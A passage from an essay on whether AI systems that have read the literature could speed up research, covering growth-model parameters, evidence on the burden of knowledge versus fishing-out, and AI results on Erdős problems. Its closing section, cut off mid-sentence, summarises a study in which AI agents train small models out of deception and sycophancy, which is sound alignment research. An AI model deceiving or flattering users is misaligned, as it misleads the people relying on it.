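| Effect of each doubling of knowledge on growth, new a | −67% | +41% |

For the wider economy, diminishing returns remain strong. Long-run growth rises from 0.97 to 1.15 per cent a year if research effort grows as before, and even full automation isn't enough to make growth accelerate. At a given stock of knowledge, the higher exponent has a larger effect than the one-off tenfold speed-up only after productivity has risen a hundredfold, which takes about 400 years at 1.15 per cent a year. The one-off speed-up therefore matters more for the economy of this century.

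Software research starts at the edge of acceleration, so the same change has a large effect. If software efficiency doubles every year when β is 1, ten doublings take ten years. When β is 0.5, the first doubling takes about ten months, the second seven and the third five, and all ten take 2.8 years. Shortly afterwards, the equation gives an infinite efficiency, which real software could not reach.

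If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, fully automated software research fades at a β of 1 and accelerates at 0.5. Any rise in a of more than 0.25 is enough to make it accelerate. Keeping pace with the literature for only a few years could be sufficient, because the acceleration would happen within those years. A reader with a large fixed capacity might therefore transform software before its capacity ran out, but it would barely have time to make a difference in the wider economy.

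A one-off gain can permanently speed up growth in the edge case where λ equals β and effort is proportional to knowledge. The powers of A then cancel, leaving a growth rate of δ times a constant, so a tenfold rise in δ makes growth permanently ten times as fast. Someone who believes that software research is already near this point has good reason to care about one-off gains in reading speed.

### The units of knowledge

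These results assume that a 1 per cent rise in the number of pieces of knowledge raises measured productivity by 1 per cent. The relationship could be quite different. Let N be the number of pieces, and suppose that measured productivity is

P = N^σ

where σ (sigma) is the percentage rise in productivity from 1 per cent more pieces. If the growth rate of N is δ L^λ N^(−β), then the growth rate of P is σ times as large. Writing N as P^(1/σ) gives

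growth rate of P = σ δ L^λ P^(−β/σ)

The difficulty parameter in terms of productivity is therefore β/σ. If a rises, β for pieces falls by the same amount, and the measured difficulty parameter falls by that amount divided by σ.

With σ = 1/3, a rise of 0.5 in access lowers the economy-wide β by 1.5, from 3.1 to 1.6 instead of 2.6. Long-run growth then nearly doubles, from 0.97 to 1.9 per cent a year. The earlier comparison with the combinatorial model used a σ of 0.16, at which the same rise would lower β by about 3.1 and remove diminishing returns altogether.

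Many papers repeat earlier findings or add very little, so knowledge probably grows more slowly than the number of papers. Comparing the rapid growth in papers with the slow growth in productivity therefore probably gives too low a value for σ. These papers also create more work for readers, who have to get through 8.5 per cent more papers each year even if knowledge grows by only 3 per cent.

In software, the correction may go in the opposite direction. A few good ideas can make a program many times as efficient, so σ could well be above 1. If efficiency rises by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in ideas, a rise of 0.5 in a lowers β only from 1 to 0.75. Fully automated research would then still accelerate if λ were 1, but would only just reach the threshold for acceleration if λ were 0.75.

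### Diminishing returns to what a reader can use

The calculations also assume that a researcher with twice as much usable knowledge makes twice as many discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues offer some justification for this by picturing an inventor who starts from a combination known to work and changes one component at a time. The number of variations to try then rises in proportion to the inventor's knowledge. If inventors could instead try every pair of pieces they knew, output could rise with the square of their knowledge.

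Most readers, though, probably begin with the papers that matter most to them, and the thousandth paper is worth less than the tenth. Suppose that output rises with usable knowledge to the power γ (gamma), where γ is below 1. The exponent, counted in pieces, becomes

φ = γa − f

so a rise in a lowers measured β by γ/σ times the rise. The table shows the economy-wide β after a rise of 0.5 in a, from a starting value of 3.1, with the long-run growth rate in brackets.

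| γ | σ = 1 | σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 (1.15%) | 1.6 (1.9%) |
| 0.5 | 2.85 (1.05%) | 2.35 (1.3%) |
| 0.1 | 3.05 (0.98%) | 2.95 (1.02%) |

In Benjamin Jones's framework, a γ of 0.1 corresponds to reading taking up a tenth of the research budget. On that assumption, even a machine that kept pace with the literature forever would hardly change economic growth. In software, with σ at 1, β would fall only from 1 to 0.95.

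The level gain also shrinks as γ falls. When γ is 1, moving from 1,000 usable papers to a million makes a researcher a thousand times as productive. When γ is 0.5, the same move makes the researcher about 32 times as productive, and when γ is 0.1, only about twice as productive.

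## How much of the decline in research productivity comes from human limits

How much a well-read AI would raise φ depends on how much the limits of human readers lower it. If those limits caused most of the long fall in research productivity, existing estimates understate φ for AI. If fishing-out caused most of it, the estimates apply to AI with little change.

### The measured decline

Most of the β estimates quoted so far go back to one paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate of total factor productivity by the number of effective researchers. It gets that number by dividing national investment in intellectual property by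 the wage of highly skilled workers. Research productivity measured this way would stay constant if φ were 1.

Research productivity fell by about 5.1 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, halving roughly every 14 years. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.65 per cent a year over the same period. Dividing 5.1 by 1.65 gives a β of 3.1, or a φ of −2.1.

Research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year because research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year while productivity growth shrank by about 0.8 per cent a year. Only the growth in effort depends on λ, the parallel-effort exponent, so β is roughly (4.3λ + 0.8) / 1.65.

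| Assumed λ | β | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row reproduces the values that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes from Bloom and colleagues. In the last row, extra researchers add nothing, so we can't infer anything about ideas from the growth in their numbers. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) accepts Bloom and colleagues' estimate if λ is 1, but finds no evidence for that assumption in their paper or data. It says a reader who rejects the assumption could reasonably doubt even that β is well above zero.

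Other choices matter less. University graduates may have become a less select group as more people went to university, which would distort the wage series. Bloom and colleagues tried two alternatives in their online appendix and got β values of 2.5 and 2.6.

None of this evidence separates human limits from fishing-out, the tendency for easier ideas to be found first. Past growth gives only the net exponent, which combines both effects. Separating them requires cases where similar people work on different ideas, or where people's access to existing knowledge changes while the ideas stay the same.

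### Older beginners and larger teams

The evidence for human limits comes mainly from researchers' careers. Benjamin Jones's 2009 paper on the burden of knowledge found that inventors were becoming more specialised. It also found that age at first invention and team size rise as knowledge grows, a result cited in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026).

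In another study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), Jones found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century. Innovators had become especially unproductive when young and did not compensate by producing more after early middle age. The decline in early output closely followed changes in the age at which people finished their doctorates.

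Mathematics is a useful check because it needs no expensive equipment, which might force researchers into teams for reasons other than the burden of knowledge. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) found that the average age at which researchers first published in a top-ranking journal rose significantly. Teams and reference lists grew too. Both also grew in artificial intelligence papers between 1983 and 2023, but changing customs may partly explain the longer reference lists, and senior authors may simply collaborate and cite more.

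These trends are real, but the later start explains very little of the decline. If all six years came off the beginning of a forty-year career, each person would do 15 per cent less research in a lifetime. Spread over a century, that is a loss of about 0.16 per cent a year, compared with a measured decline of 5.1 per cent. If the lost years would have been twice as productive as later ones, the loss would be 0.3 per cent a year. Most of that loss would not appear in the data Bloom and colleagues use, which measure research spending, because someone still at university costs a research budget little or nothing.

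Larger teams could matter more. If the average team doubled in size over fifty years and produced no more than before, output per person would fall by 1.4 per cent a year, or about a quarter of the measured decline. That is an upper limit for a doubling, since a larger team presumably produces more. We also can't infer from team size why each person is there, since some members bring knowledge their colleagues lack, while others run equipment or write code.

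The pivot penalty, which Hill and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a more direct measure of the limits on what one person can know. As Benjamin Jones explained in his San Francisco Fed talk, each new paper or patent gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far it lies from its authors' earlier work, where 1 means an area entirely new to them, though perhaps not to science. Impact falls as this distance grows, and it fell more steeply in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and more steeply still in the 2010s. Patents show the same pattern as papers.

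The penalty for moving to a new field has steepened over five decades, which is roughly what we would expect if researchers could use a falling share of existing knowledge. The penalty could also have other causes, since newcomers lack reputation and contacts, and some people move because their old line of work has dried up. But those causes would have to have become stronger over the same period to explain the steepening. The penalty can't be used to estimate what share of the aggregate decline comes from human limits, because it measures only the work of people who did move. The larger loss may be in projects that nobody attempted because the relevant knowledge was split between two people.

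### A decline with no shortage of ideas

Keeping up with colleagues can lower output per person even when ideas never get scarcer. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) show this with a deliberately simple model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. Each of N researchers has a whole-number level of knowledge and acts on average once per unit of time. They either innovate, which raises their own level by one, or assimilate, which means copying someone who knows more.

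In the most favourable version, everyone can see who is ahead. Researchers at the front innovate and the rest catch up. Just after an advance only one person is at the front, and others join by copying until one of them makes the next step. The front then moves at a speed of about

√(2N / π)

A community of 100 researchers makes 8 steps of progress per unit of time, and one of 10,000 makes 80, so output per person is 90 per cent lower in the larger community. Innovations make up 8 per cent of all actions in the smaller community and 0.8 per cent in the larger one, with the rest spent catching up.

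In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead, so each person innovates a fixed share of the time and otherwise copies a colleague chosen at random. The rate of progress then has a limit, however large the community. If everyone spends half their time innovating, two researchers advance at 0.72 steps per unit of time, and no community can exceed 1.36. The best share of time to spend on innovation falls as the community grows.

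People need time to assimilate each other's results, a limit that machines might largely avoid. If each step reached all 10,000 researchers at once, nobody would need to catch up, and the research front would advance 10,000 steps per unit of time instead of 80. Copies of one AI system that share a memory come closer to this than people do, though somebody would still have to check what went into the memory.

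But the slowdown in this model depends on how many researchers there are, not on how much they already know, so the limit affects λ, which is ½ here, and not φ. An economist who assumed that λ was 1 would wrongly attribute the falling research productivity to the stock of knowledge. Nunn and colleagues cite work by Chu and Evans whose real-world data is consistent with this. Progress per person is slower in fields with more researchers, even when the fields are equally mature. Crowding would explain this difference by size, whether it comes from assimilation or from people duplicating each other's results, while fishing-out would predict a difference by maturity.

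### Similar people, different fields

If the limits of the human mind explained most of β, we would expect it to be fairly similar wherever people do research. Bloom and colleagues estimate β for a range of fields in their 2017 working paper. Their estimate for the whole economy is 3.4, which they later revised to 3.1. For crops, they give two versions of the estimates, depending on which kinds of agricultural research they count.

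| Field | Period | Fall in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4% fall to 1.3% rise | 2.5 to −0.9 |

Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all, even though the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Density grew by 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent, so productivity fell by about 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in density. Productivity fell quickly because research effort grew quickly, and Bloom and colleagues attribute that growth in effort to the demand for better chips in so many uses.

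Human access elasticities lie between 0 and 1. If knowledge is counted by its effect on productivity, a difference in access can change β by at most 1 between two fields, yet β differs by at least 4 between corn and chips. Plant breeders surely don't face a burden of knowledge that much heavier than chip engineers. The rest of the gap has to come from the fields themselves, from differences in λ, or from the units, since a bushel per acre and a transistor per chip are hard to compare. Units are probably not the whole explanation, because with one of the alternative wage series, β is 0.2 for chip density and 0.3 for total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry.

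Medicine provides a second clue, because research productivity there has not fallen steadily. For cancer overall and for breast cancer, it rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on breast cancer was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with less than one. For drug approvals, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but by 2014 it was down by a factor of only 5.

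The burden of knowledge should grow more or less steadily, so it has trouble explaining a rise in research productivity, as does a simple version of fishing-out. Both cases would fit a pattern in which a field opens, yields its easy results and is then depleted until a new method arrives. In that account, the changes come mainly from the ideas themselves. Yet researchers' limited access to past knowledge may play a part even in drugs. In their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues mention a suggestion by Akcigit and Liu that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. Reading the whole published literature would not prevent this, because companies seldom publish their failures.

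### Evidence against fishing-out

Several economists have looked for fishing-out in other data and not found it. In the most direct challenge, *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott estimated the knowledge production function for US firms. The estimated exponent on existing knowledge was between 1.02 and 1.24, according to Almeida and colleagues. That would mean a firm's research becomes more productive, even in percentage terms, as knowledge accumulates.

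Bloom and colleagues had also studied US firms and gotten a very different answer. They followed 469 publicly traded companies across three decades and used sales growth to measure new ideas. Effective research per firm rose 3.8-fold while research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Their estimate of β was 1.1, so φ was about −0.1.

The two papers differ mainly in what they attribute to knowledge. Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research effort and attribute the entire decline to the growing stock of knowledge. Klüppel and Knott estimate the contributions of knowledge and research labour, and find that what is left over keeps declining from year to year. They agree that research productivity has fallen, but attribute the fall to something other than the stock of knowledge. They suggest two organisational causes: firms have handed over more research to universities, leaving too much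 research relative to development, and firms have become worse at managing R&D.

Those yearly leftovers could include the effect of fishing-out. If all firms draw on the same pool of ideas, its depletion affects every firm in the same year, and a comparison between firms will not detect it. Firms that are good at research would also tend to have both more knowledge and more output, which could push the estimated exponent up. Klüppel and Knott's finding that the highest research productivity of any firm has risen over time is harder to reconcile with fishing-out, since one would expect depletion to lower the maximum too. The two could still be consistent if the best firms have moved to new fields.

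If an exponent of 1.1 held for the whole economy, every doubling of knowledge would raise the growth rate by about 7 per cent, even with a fixed research force. Yet growth in the United States slowed while its research force grew rapidly. Something must have strongly offset the benefit of past knowledge, and if that offset grew in step with knowledge, a forecaster would have to treat it much like fishing-out.

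Ang and Madsen also found an exponent near 1 (0.98) in data from 26 countries between 1870 and 2010. They assume that a larger economy makes more kinds of product and spreads its research over all of them. If researchers and products both double, effort per product stays the same and so does growth, even if ideas have not become scarcer. Bloom and colleagues chose cases such as corn partly to test this explanation. Corn is a single product, and its research productivity has fallen while research on it has grown a good deal.

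Fort and colleagues question the assumption, needed to infer β from productivity growth, that growth in ideas translates one for one into growth in output. They built a panel of all US firms' patents from 1977 to 2021 and examined the link from R&D to patents separately from the link from patents to labour productivity. Patents, citations and breakthrough patents per real dollar of R&D all rose between 1977 and 2017, so the extra patents are apparently not just trivial ones. When a firm increased its R&D spending by 1 per cent, its patents rose by 0.26 per cent at the start of the period and by 0.48 per cent at the end. The link from patents to labour productivity did not weaken either.

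Growth not tied to firms' own patents did weaken after 2002, when factors common to all firms predicted relatively low growth. Fort and colleagues also explain why earlier studies found a decline. The raw number of patents per R&D dollar does fall among publicly traded companies, but those companies hold a shrinking share of US patents.

If this is right, it is a problem for both explanations. Human limits and fishing-out should each reduce the number of ideas per research dollar, but measured by patents, that number has not fallen. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect measure, because unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. They also suggest that firms may now benefit less from other firms' ideas. That would be a failure of absorption, though it would happen when firms put ideas to use.

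Abdih and Joutz (2006) had already found a similar split in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*. Using time series, they identified two separate long-run relationships, one between past and new knowledge, with strong spillovers, and one between knowledge and productivity. They called the combination a puzzle for growth theory.

Another possible explanation is who becomes a researcher, rather than what researchers have read. According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu showed in 2024 that average researcher productivity falls as more workers choose research, because later entrants are less suited to it. This effect is temporary. It would inflate a β measured on people but would not apply to identical copies of an AI system.

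### When access changes and the ideas stay the same

The cleanest evidence on absorption comes from events that made existing knowledge easier to use. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) studied one such event at the American Type Culture Collection, which stores cell lines and microorganisms, checks their identity and sends them to any scientist who needs them. Before that, biologists often had to ask a colleague for a sample, which might be contaminated or mislabeled.

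Important materials are more likely to end up in the collection, so comparing materials inside and outside it would be misleading. Articles linked to deposited materials had more than three times as many citations as similar articles. Furman and Stern therefore studied three sets of materials that were moved into the collection for reasons unrelated to their importance. Funding problems at the Salk Institute and at Sloan-Kettering led to two transfers in the early 1980s, and the third followed when a scientist left the National Cancer Institute in 1994. Other researchers could obtain all these materials before the transfers.

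That left 108 articles describing the materials. Furman and Stern matched each one with a closely related article from the same journal and year, and compared citations before and after the transfer, leaving out a window of about three years around it. Citations rose by 57 to 135 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The rise was concentrated in follow-up research on more complex subjects.

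The underlying discovery did not change, so the increase came from access. This is good evidence that researchers had been leaving usable knowledge unused, even in a field where they could have read the relevant article at any time. It also means that reading is only part of access, since an AI system with the full text of these articles would still have needed the cells.

This result, however, is a level effect and does not show a change in the exponent φ. One improvement in access multiplied the use of a given piece of knowledge by roughly 1.6 to 2.4. A change in φ would require that multiple to rise as the total stock of knowledge grew, which the study did not test. An earlier version of *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* reported that the effect increases with time since a sample was deposited, but this probably reflects preservation, because samples in private freezers get lost.

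Preservation may also leave the exponent unchanged, just as a constant lag in an AI model's training can. Suppose every piece of knowledge became unusable after 20 years without a collection. If the literature grew by 8.5 per cent a year, about a fifth of it would always be missing, and permanent storage would restore that fifth as a one-time gain. Citations also don't directly measure discoveries, and some of the new ones may have replaced citations to other work, although Furman and Stern chose specialised materials with few substitutes to limit this.

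Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields, but much of their work was little known in the West until the Soviet Union collapsed. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis compared those subfields with others where Soviet work was less advanced. After the collapse, teams outside the Soviet bloc grew more in the subfields that suddenly had the most new material to learn, and researchers in those subfields worked more with specialists.

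This supports the first half of the burden-of-knowledge argument better than any trend can, because larger teams followed a sudden increase in available knowledge. It provides little evidence on the second half, because the outcome measured was team size, and larger teams might have produced more or less per person than before. The shock also had two effects at once, since the newly visible papers gave mathematicians more to build on and revealed that some of their open problems were already solved. Estimating φ would require data on the output of new theorems for a given effort, and enough variation in the size of the shock to show how that output changes with it.

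### Skipping old knowledge

The burden-of-knowledge account assumes that people must learn what came before, but a good theory can make much of that knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers who worked with Ptolemy's model, in which everything circles the Earth, spent years mastering epicycles, the small extra loops that made its predictions fit. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre. His first model was no more accurate, but the next advance was to replace circles with ellipses, and nobody needed the epicycles for that.

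Tools can have a similar effect. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer does not need to know how chips are made. Specialisation and trade let researchers rely on other people for that knowledge, so those who use the tools may find research easier than before.

On this view, something else must explain why researchers are getting older and teams are growing. One possibility is that academic institutions have got worse. Funders who avoid risk favour established people and incremental projects, and universities keep adding hurdles for beginners. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues more generally that one should look for such explanations before drawing conclusions about ideas.

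The examples show that the burden can fall, but the career data concern whether it has fallen on average. If new theories and tools had kept up with the growth of knowledge, moving to a new field should not have become harder. The pivot penalty has also grown in patents, which academic customs can't easily explain. Another measure tracks how often new work makes old work redundant. It counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as astronomers might cite Copernicus but not earlier work on epicycles. Nunn and colleagues note that papers have become less disruptive over time by this measure, though the measure is controversial. This would suggest that revolutions like Copernicus's are getting rarer relative to the number of papers, but the reason could equally be that fewer are left to make.

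The objection implies that the more old knowledge people can safely skip, the less an AI gains by having read it.

### Dividing up the decline

A rough calculation can at least put bounds on each cause's share of the decline in research productivity. For a researcher who could use all past knowledge, the access elasticity a would be 1. The human shortfall is 1 − a, and it accounts for (1 − a) / (σβ) of the decline, where σ again converts pieces of knowledge into measured productivity. The table uses a β of 3.1.

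| Human access elasticity | Share due to limited access, σ = 1 | Share due to limited access, σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 10% |

If output rises only with the square root of what a researcher can use, every share in the table halves. The right-hand column applies if knowledge grows three times as fast as productivity. Counts of papers suggest roughly that rate, but Nunn and colleagues cite information-based measures in which knowledge grows more slowly than the number of papers, which rises exponentially. Those measures favour the left-hand column.

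On that column's assumptions, limited access explains at most about a third of the decline. Duplication and crowding explain just over a fifth if λ is 0.75, which is also an assumption. Part of this share also comes from a human limit, because people need time to catch up with one another, so the two human limits together could explain at most a little over half of the decline. If the human access elasticity is 0.5, limited access alone would explain about a sixth.

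The remainder, somewhere between just under half and nearly four fifths, is what economists usually call fishing-out. The large differences between fields and the rises and falls in medicine suggest that a good part of it does come from the ideas themselves. But the method counts whatever the other causes don't explain as fishing-out, and if Fort and colleagues are right about patents, some or even most of this remainder arises after the ideas have been found. The evidence therefore suggests that better reading could remove at most about a third of the decline, provided that σ is near 1, and it sets no firm minimum for fishing-out.

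## What AI systems that have read the literature have discovered

Nearly all of that evidence comes from human researchers. Language models have now read far more than any person could, so their discoveries offer another test of the absorption view. For several years, their apparent lack of discoveries counted against it. In February 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* reprinted a question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked a scientist in an interview. Patel said the models had memorised more or less everything people know, yet hadn't made one new connection that led to a discovery. He said even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure.

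If the burden of knowledge were the main obstacle to research, AI systems that have read the literature should have discovered something, since they don't carry that burden. The blog's author recalled a 2023 quip that the models had made such discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but was less sure of it by 2025. Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer to why AI systems hadn't made these discoveries.

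### Search without a question

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed an explanation later that year, in *LLM Daydreaming*, for why language models hadn't produced major new ideas. A trained model is frozen, so it can't learn from its own work, and Gwern knew of no person with similar amnesia who had produced a major new idea. A model also thinks only when given a task, whereas people keep making connections while their minds wander.

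Gwern suggested a "day-dreaming loop" to fill the second gap. A program draws two concepts at random from a store of facts. One model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and another judges whether the link is worth anything. The program adds good links to the store, where they can be combined with others. The loop depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. It would be expensive because almost every pair is worthless. Gwern guessed it might multiply running costs by up to 20, and few users would pay that much for an occasional insight.

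A library of a million papers contains about 500 billion pairs, so trying them all at one cent each would cost $5 billion. If the library doubled, it would contain about four times as many pairs, but a searcher with a fixed budget would still try the same number. If the share of good pairs stayed the same, the searcher would find as much as before, and φ would be 0. If the number of good pairs only doubled, their share would halve, the searcher would find half as much, and φ would be −1. The lack of background search might explain why the models had found so little, but adding it would not help a searcher get more from a larger literature. The searcher would need to be able to choose which pairs to try.

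Patel's question and Gwern's answer were about the models of 2025. AI systems have since produced hundreds of mathematical results. Some were answers that a model had looked up, while others combined ideas from separate literatures or required a new method.

### Answers already in print

Many of the early successes involved the more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that had been open for decades. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems.

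Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025) objected in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had merely taken answers from the internet. But the episode suggests that some of the field's knowledge had become unusable to the people who needed it, because the person who probably follows these problems most closely had missed ten published answers. Recovering an answer makes more existing knowledge usable, even though it adds no new knowledge.

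Models can also fail to recognise published results. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price got GPT-5.2 to prove Problem 333. They posted the proof on Christmas morning 2025 as the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The model may have found the proof independently or partly reproduced it from the paper, but its output did not mention that the problem had already been solved.

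In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using its Gemini model to go through 700 of the problems that Bloom listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so more than two thirds of its successes came from earlier work.

### Connecting separate literatures

Patel was instead asking for two published findings that nobody had put together. The classic example, which predates language models, involves Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten painfully in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood tends to be unusually thick and that its platelets clump together. Other papers reported that fish oil thins blood and reduces clumping. Hardly anyone read or cited both groups of papers.

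The information scientist Don Swanson did read both, and in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) he suggested that fish oil might help these patients. In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues published a small clinical trial in which fish oil delayed the spasms in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Swanson had made a medical discovery from publicly available facts, without running an experiment.

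The best-tested AI example comes from mathematics, where a proof serves as the test. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by picking a different distance within the grid. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point away from the edges has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, about 8n pairs of points are at distance 1. Larger grids allow better choices, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement.

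OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above 0, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of pairs per point grows slowly, rising only 25-fold when n rises by a factor of 10^100. But it still grows as a fixed power of n, which the conjecture had ruled out.

The construction starts by writing each grid point as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős's method keeps this number system and uses more and more primes to find distances that occur often. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved through ever larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors. The extra factors supply more differences of length 1. The last step projects the points from a space with many dimensions onto the plane. The construction requires number systems that can grow without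 limit while staying fairly regular. Number theorists already knew from the work of Golod and Shafarevich that such systems exist, but almost nobody had connected them with distances between points in a plane.

### How much of the proof came from reading

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checked the proof and found that it relies crucially on earlier ideas from algebraic number theory. Other mathematicians had used the same towers of number systems to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. The new step was to apply ever larger number systems to this problem.

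This is a very clear case of distant literature helping a discovery. Mathematicians can identify earlier versions of an idea, but it is harder to show that the model took the idea from those versions. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks the model probably used a particular set of recent papers, based on its written reasoning. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complains that the model's own paper did not properly cite closely related work.

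Wide reading was also only part of what the problem required. Bloom lists four things that a human would have needed to do:

- spend a lot of time on the problem
- try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős and most experts believed
- expect other number systems to be worth exploring
- know enough of the relevant number theory to finish the argument

If, for illustration, a good mathematician had a one in ten chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and the conditions were independent, one mathematician in 10,000 would meet them all. Complete knowledge of the literature would guarantee the last condition and raise the chance to one in 1,000. The remaining factor of 1,000 would have to come from effort and judgement.

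The other mathematicians' remarks support this division. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Sawin explains that the route looked unpromising because trying one larger number system at a time gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Tsimerman knew enough to consider the idea but lacked a reason to work on it for months. According to Arul Shankar, most of the model's written reasoning consisted of attempts to construct a counterexample.

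Wood believes that the group could have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together a month earlier and asked for one, but nobody had a reason to. Daniel Litt wonders whether mathematics has missed some good work because of specialisation, since the people working on a problem may not know the field that contains its solution. Both remarks fit the burden-of-knowledge argument, because the necessary knowledge existed but was spread across people who had no occasion to meet.

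The result is also evidence against part of Gwern's diagnosis. According to OpenAI, a general-purpose reasoning model produced the proof without any special machinery for searching through proof strategies, so at least one important connection was found without day-dreaming. But OpenAI had given the model a famous open problem that was 80 years old. Gwern's loop is meant to find connections that nobody has thought to ask about, and this result doesn't show whether a model could find those without the loop.

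### New methods and large releases

Whether the model found a new method depends on what counts as new. Shankar credits it with an original and ingenious idea. Bloom considers the construction a natural but very difficult generalisation of what Erdős did, and notes that it gives geometers no powerful new tool. Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

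Gowers suggests making the distinction more exact by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to try a sequence of number systems of increasing size. If an idea is already in print, the hint can simply be to look it up. He guesses that Guth and Katz's solution to a related problem about distances would need many more hints, because it used several surprising ideas that had no obvious connection to the question. On this measure, wide reading makes some hints unnecessary but doesn't make the rest easier to find. In May 2026 Gowers doubted that a preference for proofs with short sets of hints would last, and he expected AI to solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easy in hindsight.

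OpenAI's later results came in larger batches. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results in areas from group theory to lattice cryptography. An internal version of its Astra model found the solutions, using tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 in total, and then wrote each argument in a form that the proof-checking language Lean could verify. Very few people could do original work in all of those areas, so the range of results suggests that the model has wide knowledge.

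On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9 per cent of the total. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day.

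These totals settle Patel's question about whether models can discover things, but they don't show how many of the 372 advances depended on distant literature. Finding that out would require the kind of tracing that nine experts did for one proof. Counting Gowers's hints for each manuscript would also help. If most of the manuscripts needed little more than "look it up", the release would support the absorption view more strongly than if they contained long original arguments about familiar objects.

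### Automated researchers in AI safety

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing why its author chose that problem. In most sciences, researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing. Some AI safety research directly compares people and machines at making this decision.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small language models. For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing their results. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over several tests. Methods that seriously damaged the model's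 general abilities did not count.

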